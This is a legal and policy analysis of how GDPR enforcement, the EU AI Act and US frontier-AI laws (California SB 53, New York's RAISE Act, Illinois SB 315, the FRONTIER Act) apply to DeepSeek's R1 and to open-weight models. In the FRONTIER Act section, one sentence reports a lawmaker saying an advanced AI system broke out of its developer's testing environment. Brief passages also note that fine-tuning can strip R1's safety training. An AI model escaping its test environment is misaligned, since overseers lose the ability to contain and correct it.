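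A company with its main European office in one EU country deals mostly with that country's data protection authority. DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so each national authority had to act for its own territory. The authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which discussed DeepSeek on 11 February 2025. The minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025) show that other authorities were also looking into the company, and that the privacy group NOYB had filed several complaints about transfers of personal data to China. A spokesperson confirmed that several authorities had already started actions, according to The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek under scrutiny by European regulators* names France, the Netherlands and Belgium among the countries whose regulators had questioned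 DeepSeek's data collection.

At a meeting, the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general and made it the forum for coordination on DeepSeek. The board also decided to create a quick response team for urgent cases. Neither group took over national authorities' powers, so the meeting did not produce an EU-wide order.

On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to stop sending users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw the app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that she had reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

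Kamp's legal argument was narrower than the Garante's and concerned Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which covers transfers of personal data to other countries. A company can transfer data to a country if the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately. The Commission has not decided this for China, so DeepSeek had to provide safeguards that kept the protection at the European level. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not given convincing evidence that it did so. She pointed out that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no enforceable rights in China comparable to those in the EU.

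The Edge Singapore (2025) reports that Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have enforced the penalty in China. Instead she used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which lets people and organisations notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must then review the notice promptly and decide what to do. Kamp sent her notices to Apple's and Google's European subsidiaries, which, unlike DeepSeek, had businesses in the EU to protect.

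Both companies refused to block the app. Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, wrote in her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that she would file complaints against the refusals under Article 20 of the DSA. If those failed, she could use an out-of-court settlement procedure under Article 21, but it can't produce a binding decision, so her remaining options under the DSA depended on persuading the two companies.

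The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticizes the approach for making Apple and Google judge complex data protection disputes. It also warns that non-binding notices could make an app illegal in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another. Both objections are reasonable, and a court order against the app stores would have settled the matter more clearly. But Kamp turned to the app stores because she had no practical way to compel DeepSeek.

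### Downloaded weights under data protection law

The Garante's order covers data processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service", and Kamp's notice concerned the app. Neither applies to a company in Milan or Berlin that downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers. If it processes customers' data with the model, it has its own duties under the GDPR, which the local authority can enforce.

A European company that hosts R1 itself avoids transferring data to China but loses the filter on DeepSeek's own service. In DeepSeek's tests, that filter stopped most unsafe responses to jailbreaks. The company could build its own filter, but neither the order nor the notice required one or addressed this trade-off.

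Data protection law could also apply to the weights, because models can memorize personal data from their training text. The Garante asked about training data in its first letter, but in its order it found no breach concerning training.

Another part of the Berlin annual report, on the right to object to AI training, explains why a later order might achieve little. Removing personal data from a trained model may require deleting the model or retraining it with special "unlearning" methods. If the developer has published the model, someone would also have to delete every copy, which the report notes is a particular problem for open-source models. Kamp's office therefore insists that an objection must take effect before training begins. That was no longer possible for R1 when European authorities sent their first questions. An authority could still order DeepSeek to delete R1, but neither knows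 everyone who has a copy.

### Whether the AI Act applies to R1

The AI Act regulates AI models more directly than data protection law does. The European Commission explains that the Act's rules cover providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A provider is a person or organisation that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market.

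DeepSeek would have difficulty arguing that it merely put R1 online and never entered the European market, as it told the Garante. Under the definition quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially for distribution or use in the EU, even if it charges nothing. Recital 97 of the Act lists direct download among the ways to do this. A provider can also place a model on the market by building it into its own product, as DeepSeek did with its chatbot. DeepSeek also sells access to R1, so it would struggle to present the model as non-commercial.

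Most of DeepSeek's duties under the Act depend on whether R1 is a systemic-risk model. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

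R1 does not trigger the presumption of systemic risk, because even the high estimate for V3 and R1 together is less than half of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek therefore did not have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

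### Whether the Commission could have designated R1

The Act's drafters anticipated that the compute threshold would not catch every model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes individual designation as a complement to the threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute, benchmark results, and the number of users.

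R1 would have been a plausible candidate for designation in January 2025. It was very large, was trained on a great deal of data, and nearly matched o1. The main argument against designation was its training compute, but the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold would serve no purpose if that argument were decisive.

The case that R1 had high-impact capabilities became weaker with time. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, OpenAI had already released o3, which was better than both o1 and R1. R1 could therefore stop meeting the definition without becoming any safer.

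A designation would also not have been permanent. DeepSeek could have asked the Commission to reconsider after six months if it had new, detailed reasons.

The Commission could instead lower the threshold, which Article 51 requires it to adjust when necessary to reflect improvements in algorithms or hardware. Covering R1 would mean cutting the threshold by more than half, to below about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also bring in many other models. Designating a single model adds less work, but someone first has to notice the model and make the case for designating it.

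### What the open-source exemptions leave

The classification matters for R1 because open-source models not classified as posing systemic risk are exempt from several duties. To qualify under Article 53(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model must have a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The provider does not have to publish the training data to qualify. R1 appears to meet these conditions, since DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence and described its design in detail.

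The table applies the main duties to R1, using the list in the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the text of the Act. The last column shows what would change if the Commission designated the model.

| Duty | R1 as it stands | R1 if designated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | no | yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | no | yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | no | yes |
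| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | yes | yes |
| Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities | yes | yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | no | yes |

Exempting open models from some of the documentation is reasonable. Anyone can inspect R1's weights, and European companies could probably learn more about R1's design from DeepSeek's papers than they knew about o1's. But the papers are less informative about the training data. DeepSeek described V3's pre-training text as ordinary web pages and e-books, which is unlikely to count as a "sufficiently detailed" summary.

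The exemption from appointing a representative has a weaker rationale, because published weights do not help a regulator contact their developer. A representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, answers questions from the Commission's AI Office and cooperates with it, according to the summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. According to an annotated edition of *Article 54*, providers of open-source models do not have to appoint a representative unless the models present systemic risks. The Garante had treated DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative as a breach of the GDPR, but the AI Act allows DeepSeek to publish R1 without appointing one.

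Designation would remove these exemptions and require DeepSeek to assess and reduce R1's risks. DeepSeek could comply by testing future versions more thoroughly and adding safeguards to its own service, but it could not add them to copies that people had already downloaded.

### When a European company modifies R1

A European company that changes DeepSeek's model enough can become a provider itself, and might then take on the duties that DeepSeek avoids. A European regulator could reach that company far more easily than it could reach DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain when a company that changes a model becomes a provider.

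The guidelines again rely on compute. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the test is whether a modification substantially changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers the change substantial if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

V3 is a useful example because DeepSeek's own work shows how little compute a large change can take. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company modifying it would become a provider at:

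3.3 × 10^24 / 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

At the efficiency of DeepSeek's original run, that is about 930,000 GPU-hours, or $1.9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data together took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3, and an even smaller share of the operations.

If a European company had turned V3's published weights into R1, it would have doubled the model's score on competition mathematics and produced a rival to o1. But it would have used far too little compute to become a provider under the guidelines' test. A company that removes R1's safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning also uses far too little compute to become a provider.

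The test spares ordinary businesses, such as a company that adapts R1 to its own legal documents, from a model developer's paperwork. But the test uses compute to measure how much a model's capability has changed, and reinforcement learning had already made compute a poor measure of that six months before the guidelines came out.

Recital 109 of the Act limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification. A company that changed R1 enough to take on these duties would therefore document only its own changes and new training data, and DeepSeek's original work would remain exempt. Companies that build R1 into a product still have any duties that the Act attaches to that product, whether or not they modify the model.

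### The Code of Practice and the dates

According to the European Commission, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. R1 qualifies for this delay, so DeepSeek did not yet have to publish a training summary or copyright policy for it at the end of 2026, almost two years after its release. Models that DeepSeek first placed on the EU market after 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately.

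Providers can use the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must show compliance another way. No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. A signature would have made little difference to R1's safety, because the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

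The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine against DeepSeek would raise the same difficulty Kamp faced in Berlin. A withdrawal order would be more effective against a model that customers can use only through DeepSeek's service than against one they have already downloaded.

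R1's position below the threshold also gives little indication of how the Act treats larger DeepSeek models. A model with the same 37 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP if DeepSeek trained it on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3:

10^25 / (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 45 trillion tokens

Alternatively, DeepSeek could keep the 14.8 trillion tokens and increase the active parameters to about 113 billion. In either case, pre-training would cost around $16 million at V3's efficiency and DeepSeek's assumed price, which a company that owns thousands of chips could easily afford. The open-source exemptions would then not apply, even if DeepSeek published the weights. It would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, and evaluate the model's risks.

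The Commission would largely depend on DeepSeek to report the crossing, because outsiders can't verify how many tokens a developer used.

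## How laws for frontier developers were written after R1

The AI Act's drafters set their compute threshold before anyone had released a reasoning model. American states wrote their laws for frontier developers in 2025 and 2026, when legislators could take R1 into account. They had to decide whether to cover developers that use a lot of compute, companies above a certain size, or models that testers find dangerous.

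### California's expert report

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on frontier AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report counts R1 among the frontier models and compares four things a law could measure, without endorsing any bill.

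| What the law measures | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | number of employees | misses small companies with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | training compute | a weak guide to risk, and soon out of date |
| The model's abilities | score on a test of finding software flaws | nobody knows the score until after training |
| The model's impact | number of commercial users | nobody knows the number until after release |

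Bommasani and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example to argue against choosing which developers to regulate by company size. They argue that many small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, so a size test could miss important ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also have few employees by the standards of large companies. The same test could cover a huge established company that is only trying out AI.

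But DeepSeek was small only in staff, and it seems to have spent heavily on hardware. Its example is therefore a reason not to measure developers by their number of employees, but little evidence for or against measuring them by AI spending. The report warns only against "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works.

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators not to use training compute alone. They acknowledge its advantages, including that data centre owners may be able to verify it. But they share the earlier objections about better algorithms and reasoning models, and add that training compute doesn't reflect how many people use a model and that distillation and synthetic training data make it harder to calculate. If a law does use compute, they recommend it as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

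Heim and Koessler had proposed the same role for compute in 2024, and their proposal has the same weakness, since R1 would have fallen below the filter. A regulator would need another way to notice such a model. The two measures the report finds most promising are tests of dangerous abilities and evidence of impact, but both become available only late. With an open-weight model, evidence of impact comes after people have downloaded it, and the developer may not know who uses it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge these problems and want governments to develop better tests and ways of monitoring the market.

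The draft report received more than 60 responses. Some respondents considered compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who commented on the thresholds agreed that they have significant flaws.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Three weeks later, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In it, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should apply to the companies that spend the most on frontier AI, instead of using models to decide when it applies. The law would regulate everything risky that those companies do, including how they guard their secrets and check their staff.

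They argue against model thresholds first by citing OpenAI's o1-mini, which did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took less than the 10^26 operations in SB 1047. They also doubt that legislators can define training compute precisely. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release, and a law would have to specify how much of that computation counts. DeepSeek's V3 is one such case, since DeepSeek says it learned partly from the outputs of an R1-series model. If states counted compute differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

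Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might have a capable AI agent that lacks information about making pathogens and a weaker model that has it. Neither would be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. An employee might also sabotage the company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an important algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Governments regulate medicines, by contrast, product by product because a pill doesn't usually change after leaving the factory.

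A law could try to avoid proxies by applying to any model with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. Their sample trigger is simpler and covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

A company could try to stay below that amount by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one, and that such a manoeuvre would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

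They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders. They say the leaders would still pose special risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure but are wary of strict limits on who may possess powerful models, because these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments.

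The trigger of $1 billion in annual spending could miss the developer of a model like R1. SemiAnalysis's estimates put the cost of DeepSeek's servers and their operation at about $640 million a year if spread over four years, and DeepSeek shared those chips with a hedge fund. Adding a payroll of $200 million, which is surely too high, would bring the total to only $840 million. DeepSeek could have exceeded $1 billion in a year when it bought most of its chips, but on these estimates it would usually have been exempt.

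The proposal also keeps part of the assumption that only a few companies can build frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. Even if that count is right, it leaves out foreign developers like DeepSeek, whose models Americans can download.

### Whether reasoning models undo compute thresholds

In early 2025, Caputo argued more generally that laws based on pre-training compute could stop working. He starts with a possible shortage of text. One estimate put the world's supply at around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were trained on about 15 trillion. According to press reports, several leading companies were already disappointed with their latest large training runs. If further pre-training stops producing much better models, it will have reached a ceiling, which he calls the "pretraining frontier".

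Other developers could then catch up with the leaders at this ceiling. The leaders would need fewer of the best chips for pre-training, so chips would become cheaper, and some of their researchers might leave to start competitors. Progress past the ceiling would depend on new methods such as reasoning, which governments can't easily track by looking for large training runs. Regulators would have more companies to watch and less warning of what they might produce.

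Caputo suggests that regulators could track the main methods of improving models, since there are probably fewer methods than companies. They could also look for another scarce input, such as specialised data that a model needs to become good at biology.

The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that scale will matter less, and he discusses this himself. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, and companies can also use compute to generate new training data or automate their research. These uses favour the companies with the most chips, so the industry could become concentrated again after a short period of open competition.

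DeepSeek found ways to get more from each computing operation when it built R1, but a developer using the same methods with ten times the compute would expect a better model. Compute is therefore still a reasonable guide to which companies have the strongest models at a given time.

Training compute is a poor guide to which models have a particular dangerous ability, because as training becomes more efficient, models further below a fixed threshold gain that ability. A legislator who accepts that compute matters could still reject a threshold of 10^26 operations because it covers too few models.

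### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its $100 million threshold for training cost. It mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

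Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers post these reports on their websites, whereas the EU requires them to send similar information directly to regulators. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and include the results of their risk assessments in the reports.

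This revenue threshold is a general company measure of the kind the California report had advised against three months earlier. A developer that gives its models away may have little revenue, however powerful the models are. DeepSeek charged close to its own costs for R1. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, it might have to list the languages the model can handle but not report the results of any tests of whether it could help with weapons. The definition also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, though, so High-Flyer's income could put DeepSeek over the revenue threshold.

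California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, so being based in China does not exempt a company. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although California would have trouble collecting them from a Chinese company.

### New York's RAISE Act and its lost distillation clause

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives two ways for a model to count as a frontier model under that version:

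- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the compute cost more than $100 million.
- Its developer made it by distilling a frontier model, and the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

The duties in New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The duties applied only if the developer also made its models available to New York residents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

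The distillation clause dealt with a weakness of compute thresholds. A large company could train a huge model, use its outputs to train a much smaller one, and release only the small one. The small model might have most of the large one's abilities even if training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the clause would still have covered it.

The clause may not have covered DeepSeek, although American companies accused it of distilling their models and V3's final run cost $5.6 million, just above the $5 million threshold. The clause applied only to models distilled from a frontier model, and GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, was not one. Even if a newer OpenAI model did qualify, DeepSeek would have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, far more than its reported cost for V3 and R1.

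The six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs were further from meeting the bill's definition of a frontier model. R1 itself did not meet it, and fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter distilled model would have cost about $3,000 at V3's efficiency and the chip price DeepSeek assumed. The distillation clause would mainly have affected large companies that distilled their own models.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

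New York's final RAISE Act uses California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It no longer includes the $100 million training-cost criterion or the distillation clause. A model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations to qualify. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews gives the revenue threshold as $500 million, the same as California's, and reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. A large company's distilled model can now fall outside the definition if its own training stays below the compute threshold.

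Of the three states' laws, New York's has the clearest territorial wording. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the law as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". If a Manhattan bank downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, the model would arguably be operating in New York, wherever its developer was. Enforcement starts in January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

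### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as close to those of California and New York, so the compute threshold is again 10^26 operations. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold for large developers, $500 million.

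The Illinois law adds a new requirement that large developers hire an independent organisation every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York rely more on what developers report about themselves. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state can fine companies that violate the law, with a separate penalty for repeat violations.

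Audits could improve the information a state gets from companies already covered by its law, but they do not help the state find developers that the thresholds exclude.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would replace most of these state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It develops one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

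The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were thinking largely of American companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin says that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels of duties. The revenue and spending thresholds apply to the previous 36 months, and each level adds duties to those of the level above it in the table.

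| Level | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | publish and follow a risk framework; register with the government; pay for an annual audit |
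| Very large | frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

This combines the two approaches in the earlier debate, since a company qualifies as a frontier developer based on compute, and how much it must do depends on its finances. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called a mixed trigger a possible intermediate step towards their own proposal.

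The large level would fit a company like DeepSeek better than the states' revenue threshold does, because it would require a developer with modest revenue but heavy spending to publish a risk framework. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.9 billion to buy and operate over three years, which is above the $1 billion threshold.

The bill counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". Buying Nvidia's chips would probably qualify, but it is doubtful that salaries a Chinese company pays in Hangzhou would. The bill also counts affiliates' revenue and spending, but it defines an affiliate as a company connected through an intermediary. Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns a developer directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

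The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model. So an American company apparently couldn't excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a Chinese open-weight model would give the same help.

The compute threshold also counts every stage of training, including reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. This addresses part of the criticism about reasoning models, but the bill still excludes the compute a model uses when it answers.

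A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but lowering it would take another act of Congress. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust its threshold in light of better algorithms.

The bill applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so foreign developers with American customers are not exempt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the U.S. Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order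 would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violations of an order could cost $10 million a day.

An order could stop an American company from releasing a model, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou and could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. It also could not apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if the Secretary considered that model an imminent danger.

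The original bill would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

After Democrats won the House in November 2026, Trahan began to rework the bill, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of the changes they describe affects the thresholds or foreign developers.

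### The White House's voluntary vetting

The Trump administration separately sought cooperation from companies. President Trump signed an executive order on AI's catastrophic risks on 2 June 2026. The White House then prepared a framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models and went over the details with staff from large technology companies on 4 August.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House's planned review would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. The article relies on three anonymous sources familiar with the plan because the White House had not yet published the framework.

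The exemption has a practical basis. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the leading American ones, and a review of the strongest models gives the government the earliest warning of new abilities. But the plan omits the models for which a review before release matters most, because a developer can't withdraw an open model if someone finds a problem later.

The framework is the only measure in this group that distinguishes American from foreign developers, and the only one that distinguishes open from closed models. Companies take part by choice, so it has no legal penalties.

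### Would DeepSeek's models be covered?

None of these texts covers R1, mostly because its training compute, even with V3's included, was less than a twentieth of the American threshold. Revenue and spending don't matter under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act unless a developer crosses that threshold first.

To cross the threshold, DeepSeek would need a training run about thirty times the size of V3's, which used 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At V3's efficiency, such a run would take about 81 million GPU-hours and cost $162 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek would take about 11 months to complete it.

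Whether these laws cover DeepSeek's newest model at the end of 2026 therefore depends on how much larger its training runs have become. If its compute doubled every six months, the rate that Sastry and colleagues found for notable AI systems, it would have grown sixteenfold in the two years after V3:

16 × 3.3 × 10^24 ≈ 5.3 × 10^25

That is only about half the American threshold. This rough projection suggests that DeepSeek would have had to grow unusually fast for its newest model to count.

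The last column of the table shows what would change if an American company had trained the same open-weight models. This separates the effect of the threshold from that of nationality.

| Text | R1 | DeepSeek's newest model | If the developer were American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | probably not; annual spending below $1 billion | only if annual spending exceeds $1 billion | no change |
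| California, SB 53 | no; too little compute | probably not, for the same reason | no change |
| New York, RAISE Act of June 2025 | no; too little compute, and too little spending for the distillation clause to matter | probably not, for the same reasons | no change |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | no; too little compute | probably not, for the same reason | no change |
| Illinois, SB 315 | no; too little compute | probably not, for the same reason | no change |
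| FRONTIER Act | no; too little compute | probably not, for the same reason | no change |
| White House vetting | no; foreign and open-weight | no; foreign and open-weight | still exempt because the weights are open |

These laws would not have imposed any duties on an American company for releasing R1, so the gap that R1 exposed is partly domestic. A state could close it by lowering its compute threshold or adding a test of what models can do.

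DeepSeek's nationality would start to matter if it crossed 10^26 operations. It would then have the same legal duties as an American frontier developer, at least in New York and under the FRONTIER Act if its model was in use there. But an American developer has offices, staff and bank accounts that a court can reach. An attorney general would have trouble enforcing a judgment against DeepSeek, the same problem that led Berlin's data protection commissioner not to impose a fine.

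## How many developers came near the frontier in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek probably stayed below the American compute thresholds, but laws for frontier developers could still cover most of the risk if almost no other developers came close to the leaders. The number that did depends on the cut-off used for "close".

| Cut-off | American developers | Chinese developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the lead at some point since R1 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and, barely, xAI | none | 4 |
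| Within eight months of the lead in mid-2026 | those four and Meta | Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek | 9 |
| Reached the level of R1 | at least those five | at least those four | 9 or more |

Only the count of leaders fully supports the few-developers assumption. The nine developers within eight months of the frontier are still few, but four of them are in China, so the claim about legal reach fails. The number of developers that have reached R1's level contradicts the assumption and can only rise.

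### Who has held the lead

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o3 reached 147.3 in April 2025. xAI's Grok 4 beat it in July by less than 0.2 points, well within the margin of error, and OpenAI retook the lead in August when GPT-5 scored 150. Google took the lead in November with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5. Google and OpenAI then alternated in the lead until April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4.

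In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, came third, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That was the highest place a Chinese model reached in these overall rankings. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

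Chinese developers have done better on narrower measures. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job on its own. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) credits this finding to Bloomberg Intelligence. A law that covered only companies with the best general model would therefore have missed the company with the top-ranked model for one commercially important task.

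### Measuring a lag

The second cut-off requires measuring how many months a developer is behind the frontier. Epoch AI has estimated this lag for open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an earlier estimate of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

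"Not significantly better" is a generous test for open models. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag for 2026 would be six months.

Even with exact scores, the number of months a model is behind would depend on which other models existed to compare it with. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6, above GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Kimi K2.6 could reasonably be called either five or eight months behind.

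The United States government has its own evaluations, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first, from September 2025. CAISI compared R1, an updated R1 from May 2025 and the later V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI did not estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was.

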